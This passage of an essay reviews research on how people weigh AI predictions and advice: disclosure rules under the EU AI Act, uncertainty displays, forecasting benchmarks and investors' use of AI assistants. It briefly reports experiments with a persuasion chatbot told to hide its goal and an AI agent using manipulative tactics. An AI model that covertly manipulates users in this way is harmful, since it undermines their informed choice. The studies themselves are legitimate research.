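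One disclosure did weaken a chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal. Support for the policy then rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants thought of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure made the difference. The order to hide the goal may have mattered most, since it sounds more deceptive than an ordinary interest such as a bank's bonus.

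People may also need a judgment of their own to fall back on before they discount advice whose source has disclosed an interest. Someone who distrusts an argument about a policy can return to their earlier opinion, but an investor who distrusts the bank's chatbot still has to compare two sets of fees, and over a third of investors got that comparison wrong without help. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has varied both the bluntness of the disclosure and the difficulty of the question. If it is right, disclosing an interest will reduce deference least for difficult forecasts, where people's own judgment is weakest.

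*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that reveals an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw it rated the agent's advice as more biased, but their intention to rely on the advice changed less than their ratings did. General trust in AI fell among people who dealt with the manipulative agent, whether or not they saw the interface, which could also put them off trustworthy systems.

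### What Article 50 requires and what it can do

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

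The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the other duties. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must label them visibly, but text that has had human review or editorial control is exempt. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report, confirms that this duty has taken effect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

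Article 50 requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, which nearly all of its users already know. Many forecasts fall outside its rules. The Commission's guidelines exempt short sequences of numbers from the marking duty, so a bare "12%" needs no mark. An analyst who consults an AI and then advises a client in person need not mention it, because the AI does not communicate with the client directly. A newspaper can publish an AI-written election forecast without a label if an editor has checked its substance. Article 50 therefore lets human forecasters keep quiet about using AI in the situations where Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduces trust in them. It does not require anyone to publish a track record or to say who profits.

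The European Commission expects the notice to help people calibrate their trust. A label that only identifies an AI can't do that, because it is the same for good and bad systems. Suppose the label lowered the weight people give an AI forecast from 0.8 to 0.5. For a person with an error spread of 20 and an AI with a spread of 10, the error of the final forecast would rise from 8.9 to 11.2. If the AI's spread were 40, the error would fall from 32.2 to 22.4. In the experiments on persuasion, however, the label had hardly any effect.

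Disclosing the source is more useful when people can't tell whether it is a person or an AI. When Gallegos and colleagues showed readers messages without a label, 39% thought a person had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People may want to know the source even if it doesn't change their minds, and that is reason enough to label it.

To protect people from biased advice, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would have the notice also state a persuasive system's purpose. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to name the sponsor. Herweg, in a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), goes further and wants to require providers to align their advice with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits. Audits would matter for disclosures too, because a statement of purpose depends on what the company chooses to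 report, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. Accuracy figures have the same weakness, since a company can improve its record by leaving out the questions it got wrong.

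## How showing uncertainty changes deference

People can learn from a published accuracy figure how good a system is in general, but not whether a particular forecast is one of its better ones. They can judge that from a probability, a range or a statement of confidence. Seeing this information may lead people to follow the system less often on all forecasts, or to follow it where it is likely to be right and rely on themselves elsewhere.

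Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 answers right and a person accepts nine in ten of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If a general warning makes them accept only six in ten, they accept 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They now reject 30 more answers, 21 of which were right, so the warning helps only if they answer more than 70% of those 30 questions correctly themselves. A display that distinguishes the system's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones could do much better, for example by leading them to accept 60 of the right answers and only 12 of the wrong ones.

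### What a reader can do with each display

A single-number forecast, such as sales of 500 units, doesn't include its likely error, so the reader has to estimate that from the forecaster's record.

A range of 450 to 550 units lets a reader work out how much weight to give the forecast, provided that the forecaster states how often the true figure falls inside such ranges. Without that percentage, the range is little more useful than a single number. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 26 when the percentage is 95% and about 74 when it is 50%. By the formula for the best weight on advice, a reader whose own errors have a standard deviation of 50 should give the forecast a weight of 0.79 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

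If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, someone who has no relevant information beyond the forecaster's should adopt that probability, and someone with evidence of their own should combine it with the forecast.

A confidence score describes how likely an answer is to be right. If a system predicts rain with 80% confidence, predictions like that should come true 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that amounts to an 80% chance of rain. Forecasters sometimes also rate their confidence in the model behind a forecast. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* examines whether people can combine such a rating with a chart of likely temperatures. A sensible reader who sees a 70% chance of frost and a low rating would shift their estimate from 70% towards the usual frequency of frost.

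A verbal hedge such as "probably" indicates which way a forecast leans and roughly how strongly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should I Trust This?* that people differ widely in what they take a phrase like "very confident" to mean. Two readers of the same hedge may therefore reasonably reach different conclusions.

### From 30% to 63%

How far should a forecast move someone who already has a view? Suppose a person puts an event at 30%, and a system that is right 80% of the time predicts that it will happen. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

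new odds = old odds × (chance of this prediction if the event will happen / chance of this prediction if it won't)

The person's 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. If the system is right 80% of the time whether or not the event happens, it predicts the event in 80% of cases where the event happens and 20% of cases where it doesn't. A prediction that the event will happen therefore multiplies the odds by 80/20, or four. The new odds are 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or 63%.

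Suppose the system gives only the word "likely". The reader knows that the odds should rise, but not by how much. If the system is right 55% of the time, the updated probability is 34%, barely a change. If it is right 95% of the time, the updated probability is 89%. Without the accuracy figure, "likely" could mean either of these, anything in between, or something outside that range.

The fourfold increase in the odds also depends on the system's errors being independent of the person's, as the best weight on advice does. If both relied on the same clues, the odds should usually rise by less, and someone who doesn't know how the system works can seldom judge how much less.

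### What people do when told "more likely"

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), a July 2026 paper, tested how people respond to AI advice with and without information about its accuracy. Its 377 American participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could change their answer. A $6 bonus depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Half of the participants learned nothing about the AI. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, and with each recommendation they saw its success rates, about 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21.

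Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The changes they did make nearly always went in the direction of the recommendation, but their size had little to do with the odds rule. Applying the rule to the AI's actual success rates on the photographs gives these comparisons, in percentage points:

| First answer | Recommendation | Average change | Change by the odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
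| 10% or less | Over 21 | +29 | about +4 |
| 40 to 50% | Over 21 | +8 | about +24 |
| 50 to 60% | Under 21 | −8 | about −32 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | −20 | about −7 |

People who were unsure moved their answers much too little toward the recommendation, and people who were nearly certain of the opposite moved theirs too far. People who had answered 90% or more, or 10% or less, barely changed their answers when the recommendation agreed with them.

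The last column is based on the assumption that the AI's errors were independent of the participants', which was not quite true because both judged the same photograph. The AI and the participants agreed in 62.5% of cases, compared with about 56% if their errors had been independent. The changes participants should have made are therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, but not small enough to close the gap in the middle rows. The large changes at the extremes may have been more sensible than they look. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many of those who answered 2% can't have had good reason to be so certain, and the AI's disagreement may have reminded them of that.

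A simple rule describes average behaviour well. Under this rule, people keep their first answer if it is already on the side of 50% that the AI recommends, and otherwise move 56% of the way to 50%. The 56% is the only fitted number, and the rule captures 91% of the variation that could be predicted from the first answer and the recommendation. A distorted version of the odds rule, with three fitted numbers, captures 42%. For the person who started at 30%, the simple rule gives 41%, whether the AI is right 55% of the time or 95%.

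Someone who followed the rule strictly would always stop short of 50%, so they would never change their mind about which outcome was more likely. Participants did not follow it strictly, and their final answers were on the correct side 66.2% of the time. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most of them would have done better to copy it. The distorted odds rule fits about a third of participants better, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer.

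Telling people the AI's success rates made almost no difference to how they revised. The rates were exactly the figures needed to apply the odds rule, but few people are likely to do the arithmetic 160 times. Participants who weren't told the rates guessed the AI's overall accuracy about as well as those who were (67% against 68% on average), so there was little to correct. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate did give its recommendations more weight.

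A probability from the system would spare people only some of this work. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, professional radiologists saw an AI's probability for each possible finding on an X-ray. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the AI did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

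### Probabilities in weather forecasts

People do better with probabilities when they have to act on a forecast but have little information of their own to combine with it. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported such a benefit in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc (2014) details the method and results of three experiments in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

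In the largest study, 304 students at the University of Washington each ran a simulated company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students who finished with enough in their budget earned real money.

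Everyone saw a predicted temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100 "like this", and others saw a recommendation to salt or not to salt from a decision aid that applied the 17% rule. On half of the days the forecasts missed by 3.3°F on average and on the other half by 6.5°F. The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per day, on average, than the best possible decisions would have:

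| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Doubling the forecast errors hurt all the students, but it did the least harm to those who saw the probability of freezing. On the days with larger errors, that probability was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every day. Students who saw only temperatures could not know this. They lost trust in the forecasts and salted less often, while students who saw probabilities salted more often.

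The probabilities also changed how students acted on forecasts in a way that depended on the risk, with less salting on low-risk days and more on higher-risk days. When the chance of freezing was below 17%, students who saw it wasted salt on 16% of days, compared with 26% for the others. When it was 17% or higher, they salted on 77% of days, compared with 70%.

The decision aid gave the best possible advice, yet students who saw it did about as badly as those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, which a recommendation alone doesn't allow. A probability lets someone defer to the forecaster about the weather and still decide what chance of freezing justifies spending $1,000 on salt. But the few students who reported using a percentage as their cut-off gave an average of about 31%, almost twice the right figure. When the chance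 was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than students who didn't.

Showing the recommendation and the probability together led to better decisions than showing the temperature alone. But *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract that seems to describe the same research, reports that the combination was no improvement over the probability alone.

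These results depend on the order in which students saw the forecasts. The figures in the table come from the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the large errors first, showing probabilities made no reliable difference, and trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved. Showing probabilities may be better at preserving trust in a forecaster than at restoring it.

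### What a range costs in trust

Forecasters often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. The best evidence on this concerns statistics about the present, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, some also saw a range, and some read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

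Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, so a random reader of the bare figure would trust it more than a random reader of the range would about 54 times in 100. The verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust by 0.55 standard deviations, or about 65 times in 100 by the same comparison. Trust in the people who produced the figure hardly changed with a range (−0.03) and fell slightly with the verbal statement (−0.21). Words such as "estimated" did not lower trust, but only because readers did not seem to notice any uncertainty in them.

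Van der Bles and colleagues then repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about the UK labour market. Readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much. In a later experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found that showing uncertainty reduced trust in COVID-19 figures slightly at most, and did not reduce trust in their source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

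Showing a range lowers trust only a little, but people may not use the range well. In one of their 2020 experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure. This made no reliable difference to how uncertain participants thought the figure was. Each participant saw only one range, so they probably could not tell whether it was wide or narrow. If people react to the presence of a range but not to its width, showing ranges will slightly lower trust in every figure, including the precise ones.

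Trust ratings also don't measure what people do with the figure. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found no systematic research on how uncertainty about facts changes people's decisions, though it found much more on uncertainty about the future.

### Confidence scores and who corrects whom

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether showing a confidence score makes people defer at the right moments. They criticise earlier studies that counted any rise in trust as a success. In one of these, by Lai and Tan, an AI detected deception with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy and explanations of its predictions made them accept its answers more often, whether right or wrong. Their results improved only because the AI was so much better that following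 it more often was bound to help.

To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues chose a task in which people could roughly match the model. Their 72 participants saw facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experimenters trained participants first, paid them 5 cents for each correct prediction and took away 2 cents for each wrong one. Some participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was correct on similar people, such as eight times out of ten. The model was well calibrated, so these figures were accurate. In some conditions participants saw the model's prediction, and in others they decided whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction.

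As intended, participants who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when it was more confident, even when they could not see its prediction. But their decisions did not become more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain that people also need information the model lacks. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the half of cases where it is confident and 60% of the time on the other half, which makes 75% overall. A person who follows the confident predictions and decides the rest alone will reach 80% overall if they are right on 70% of the cases they decide. If they are right on 60% of those cases, they stay at 75%, and if they are right on 55%, they do worse than if they had always followed the model. People and models often find the same cases hard, so a person may know when to distrust a forecast and still be unable to make a better one.

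In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues explained individual predictions by showing how each fact contributed to them. They found no noticeable sign that these explanations helped people tell which predictions to trust.

The first experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

### Hedges and highlights in chatbots

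Chatbots mostly express uncertainty in words, and these can change people's behaviour abruptly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
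| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 judgments for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to be chance, although many speakers would use the two interchangeably. An answer that starts with "I'm not sure" might still be the best available, but people almost never used such answers.

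Kim and colleagues (2024) studied first-person hedges by a chatbot, such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Warren and colleagues' summary, these hedges changed how much people trusted and relied on the chatbot, and the effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing. This makes it hard to use hedges to get people to defer more when the chatbot is more likely to be right, because the wording would have to track the chance of error closely and readers would have to interpret it in the same way.

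Unhedged answers cause a different problem, which is that readers can overestimate their accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and their explanations. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. For example, if people rate a group of answers 90% likely to be right and 60% of them are, that group contributes a gap of 30 points. The error was much lower for the models than for the people, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. So the models' confidence scores contained usable information about their reliability that the standard explanations did not convey to readers.

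*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared marking uncertainty at three levels: single words or word fragments, the relations that the answer states, and the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at spotting its errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. Perhaps people took the marks to mean that someone had already checked the answer. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more of the correct answers. None of these results clearly shows deference following accuracy.

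Warren and colleagues tested simpler displays on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question, which was about houseplant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with no indicator, with sources, or with high or low confidence, which the chatbot expressed as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in its wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

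On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much. Both differences are small, given that someone who took the percentages literally would rate an 85% answer far above a 30% one. Participants also trusted percentages slightly less than the labels "high" and "low" (d = 0.13), possibly because a percentage states the chance of error, which would put off people who want a near-perfect answer, like Dietvorst and Bharti's participants.

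The effects may also be weak because people interpret confidence scores differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users about confidence displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, some as the proportion of the answer that was right, and some as the proportion based on the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Only people who read the figure as the chance of being right can use it in the odds rule. Those who believe the AI has already checked its answer will see no need to check it themselves.

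In the road-salting and income experiments, where showing uncertainty led people to defer more when the forecast was more accurate, the displays were well-calibrated numbers that referred to a specific outcome and varied from case to case. Participants also saw many cases in a row and learned the result of each one, so they could learn what the numbers meant. Participants in the chatbot screenshot experiment saw only one answer, and those who judged faces never learned anyone's age. The road-salting and income experiments gave everyone feedback, so they can't show how much it contributed. A display that works over 120 days with nightly results may not work for a chatbot's single answer about next year.

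### When the stated confidence is wrong

All of this assumes that the stated probabilities are correct. The road-salting forecasts became less precise in the second half of the experiment for most of the students LeClerc analysed, but their probabilities stayed correct. If a system is overconfident, even a reader who uses its probabilities properly will trust its forecasts too much.

Take the person who starts at 30% again, and suppose that the system's stated accuracy differs from its real accuracy. The table shows where the odds rule takes them, where it should have taken them, and how much the mistake adds to their expected Brier score, on the version that runs from 0 to 2. The last column shows what they would have added by ignoring the system and staying at 30%:

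| Stated accuracy | Real accuracy | Person's answer | Correct answer | Added error | Added error if they ignore the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 63% | 39% | 0.115 | 0.017 |
| 60% | 80% | 39% | 63% | 0.115 | 0.220 |

Overstating a system's accuracy does as much damage, compared with a correct statement, as understating it by the same amount. But a person who believes the understated figure still does better than one who ignores the system, while a person who believes the overstated figure does much worse. Most people in the experiments adjusted their forecasts less than the system's stated confidence warranted. This gives them some accidental protection against overconfident systems, but it makes their forecasts worse when the stated confidence is accurate.

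People also lose more trust in a system after a confident mistake. After participants rated the chatbot, Warren and colleagues told them whether its answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 when it was right. It fell further when the wrong answer came with high confidence rather than low, though the confidence indicators made much less difference than whether the answer was right. In the interviews, people found a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable, and one participant said that a confident mistake would probably make them stop using AI.

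Warren and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to err on the side of low confidence. The arithmetic supports this for small errors, but if a system hedged every answer, people couldn't use the hedges to tell its doubtful answers from its good ones. They would also discard many good answers, since people in *Relying on the Unreliable* almost never used an answer that began with "I'm not sure".

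A user could detect overconfidence by counting how many of a system's 80%-confidence forecasts came true. Out of 25 such forecasts, a system that is right only 60% of the time would on average get 15 right instead of 20, and a well-calibrated system would seldom do that badly by chance. Someone who checks the weather every morning could gather 25 such forecasts in a season, but on questions that take longer to resolve, a company could replace its chatbot's model several times before 25 results were in.

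## What this implies for public reliance on AI predictions

Few people track how often their forecaster is right, and a chatbot's record would be hard to track when it answers a question about mortgage rates in March and one about a football transfer in June. Tracking was easier in the experiments, where participants usually saw a preselected forecast, often as a bare number, and many learned the outcome within seconds. Some of the results depend on those conditions, but others should hold without them.

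### How asking a chatbot differs from an experiment

People who ask a chatbot have chosen their own adviser, and in the geopolitical experiments that choice was where preferences mattered. Public aversion to AI should therefore show up mainly as people not asking it. Those who do ask will probably use its answer about as much as a person's, as Musso and Kappes's participants did with investment advice.

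Many people who ask an AI for a prediction will have no estimate of their own. Participants in judge-advisor experiments had to write down a first guess, which gave them something to defend, and they typically moved only about a third of the way towards the advice. That habit may not carry over to someone who asks a chatbot how likely a recession is without having a number in mind. Unless they reject the AI's answer, they will adopt it as their own.

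Users can also shape an AI's answer by how they word the question. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran a paid investment experiment in which 374 participants had a search engine, a chatbot or neither. The chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. But users could also prompt an unbiased chatbot into confirming what they already wanted to believe. Someone who does this looks very deferential to the AI while following their own opinion. Participants in the older experiments couldn't do this because the experimenters had fixed the advice they saw.

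A chatbot's reasons help users who can check them, but many users don't. Investors took a chatbot's advice and chose the worse index fund when they could have compared the fees, and a forecast is harder to check than a fee. The chatbot's hedges are also a poor guide, because people react very differently to similar wordings.

People seldom see a chatbot's forecast beside competing ones. This should make them more willing to follow it, since both large meta-analyses found less aversion to AI when participants judged a single source than when they compared AI with a human. Seeing only one forecast also hides disagreement that a page of search results might have revealed.

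When an AI assistant consults rival forecasters for a user, how it weights them matters. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* reports tests from mid-2024 in which eight models rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. But when the prompt listed ten past predictions from each and asked for a bet, the models mostly favoured the algorithm, even when it had the worse record. In January 2026, GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 rated the two about equally and were better than the earlier models at betting on whichever had the stronger record, though they still leaned slightly towards the algorithm.

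The biggest difference between kinds of forecast is probably how soon users get feedback. Someone who uses a weather app learns by the evening whether it was right, so the experiments in which people watched a model make errors are a fair guide to how they will react. Someone who uses a forecast about next year remains in the position of the participants who had seen neither forecaster perform, about two thirds of whom bet on the model. Aversion after errors should be weak for such questions, except when a failed forecast makes the news. But without feedback, users who rely on a system too much also have nothing to correct them.

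### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Until the middle of 2025, the evidence supported people who preferred a good human forecaster to an AI. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reported that experts were still significantly ahead of the best models. Its straight-line projection had the models catching up before May 2027, and they did so about a year early.

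The clearest record comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pits AI bots against a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the ten best bots, combined into a team, against the professionals. Zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots lost:

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
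|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% interval of −4.9 to 2.4 for the spring score. The summer gap was smaller still, and if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The best individual people still beat the best individual bots. Professionals took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

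ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

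Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute warns that its statistical link between the two periods weakens with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results point to the same conclusion and don't have this problem, because the professionals make new forecasts in each round.

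The results are closer when AI systems are compared with crowds. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price, which already combines many people's forecasts. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026 no entrant had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the 527 entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So where a busy prediction market exists, people can get a forecast about as good as the best AI's by looking up the price.

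Some earlier papers claimed parity using questions whose answers already existed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, treats such tests as error-prone and inconclusive because information about the outcome can leak into what the model sees. The 2026 results from Metaculus and ForecastBench concern questions that were open when the systems answered them.

Most people don't use the systems that did best. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning. Someone who types a question into a chatbot usually gets one answer from one model. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an ordinary bot is much worse than the best ones. Tournament questions also concern public events with plenty of news coverage. A chatbot has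 much less information about whether a particular restaurant will survive the winter, so the restaurant's owner has good reason to give its forecast less weight.

When forecasting public events, most people should probably defer to a good AI system more than participants in the experiments deferred to advice. The best bots now match professional forecasters, and few people forecast that well, so most people should usually give such a system's forecast well over half the weight when combining it with their own.

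The human forecasts in these comparisons also draw partly on AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks the open question is how much human supervision the AI systems still need.

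### Whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts

A good forecast helps only if people use it well. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), in which 991 participants could consult an AI assistant while answering six forecasting questions. One group's assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no predictions.

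Both forecasting assistants made people 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the one instructed to give poor advice helped about as much as the good one, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Since even the bad assistant helped, most participants' own forecasts probably had a lot of room for improvement. A rise in users' accuracy therefore doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad.

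These assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. Even in late 2024, the best bots trailed professional forecasters by about ten points on Metaculus. Today's assistants should help more. People may also have less to add to the assistants' forecasts, as in the experiments where participants would have done better to copy the algorithm's forecast than to adjust it.

### What investors do with AI advice

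The best evidence of everyday reliance on AI comes from personal finance, although surveys disagree about how common it is. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) reports that 75% of investors use AI for decisions. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a Fidelity International finding that 23% of British retail investors (people investing their own money) use generative AI to support investment decisions. The share was 36% among those under 35 and 5% among those over 55. The surveys covered different populations and asked about different kinds of use, and both companies sell investments.

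People may use AI without being influenced by it. *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (Diamant, 2026) describes an HSBC survey in which 57% of affluent American investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% said it had influenced their latest investment decision more than anything else. HSBC, which sells human advice, presents this as evidence that people still rely on professionals. The result may also reflect how people like to describe their decisions, since in the experiments, what people said about their advisers predicted little about what they did.

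Trading records avoid that problem. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies customers of an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant running on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later purchases. Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare the change in each adopter's purchases with the change over the same period among people who had not yet adopted it. This removes the effect of anything that affected all investors at once, such as a rising market.

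After adoption, investment in index funds, which hold a whole market instead of a few chosen companies, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that this was about 23% of the earlier level, which implies that index funds rose from about 33% of new purchases to 41%. Baldinger estimates that better diversification was worth an average of 0.43 percentage points of expected return a year, or $215 on a $50,000 portfolio, and more than twice as much for previously the least diversified investors.

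When the assistant recommended buying something, investors bought it within ten trading days 36% of the time. Some would have bought it anyway, but probably not most, because investors asked about buying a fund in only 3.5% of their prompts, while the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers.

A change the platform made in December 2025 provides a stronger test. It rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage specific recommendations, then reversed this in January. The share of answers that recommended a particular purchase rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points, then fell by 8. Investors did not choose the change, so their own growing interest in index funds can't easily explain the shift in purchases. The size of the effect is less certain. If purchases followed recommendations in proportion, the reversal should have had almost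 twice the effect of the first change, but both moved funds' share by the same amount.

Investors were also more likely to follow answers that referred to their own holdings, but other personal details made no detectable difference. Similarly, in the experiments on medical AI, patients' resistance disappeared once they believed the system would take their circumstances into account. Gupta argues that the assistant succeeded where years of generic advice from finance professors had failed because it could explain why an investor's particular portfolio needed changing.

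These investors had linked their accounts to a platform with an AI assistant, so they were probably more open to its advice than most people. The advice was also unusually safe. The case for buying an index fund is that few people can predict which companies will do best, so investors could follow the advice without relying on anyone's forecast of how particular companies would perform.

Language models give different advice to people who ask for a list of stocks. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock recommendations from several language models every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies, chosen mainly by how much media attention they received, and these portfolios did not earn significantly more than comparable investments. Deferring to the same kind of system can therefore improve or worsen a portfolio,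 depending on what the investor asks for. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related questions to a Chinese AI platform and found that they covered a wide range of topics and varied with users' financial sophistication.

### Wrong answers that raise confidence

The index fund buyers benefited because the advice was sound. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied bad advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model that the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

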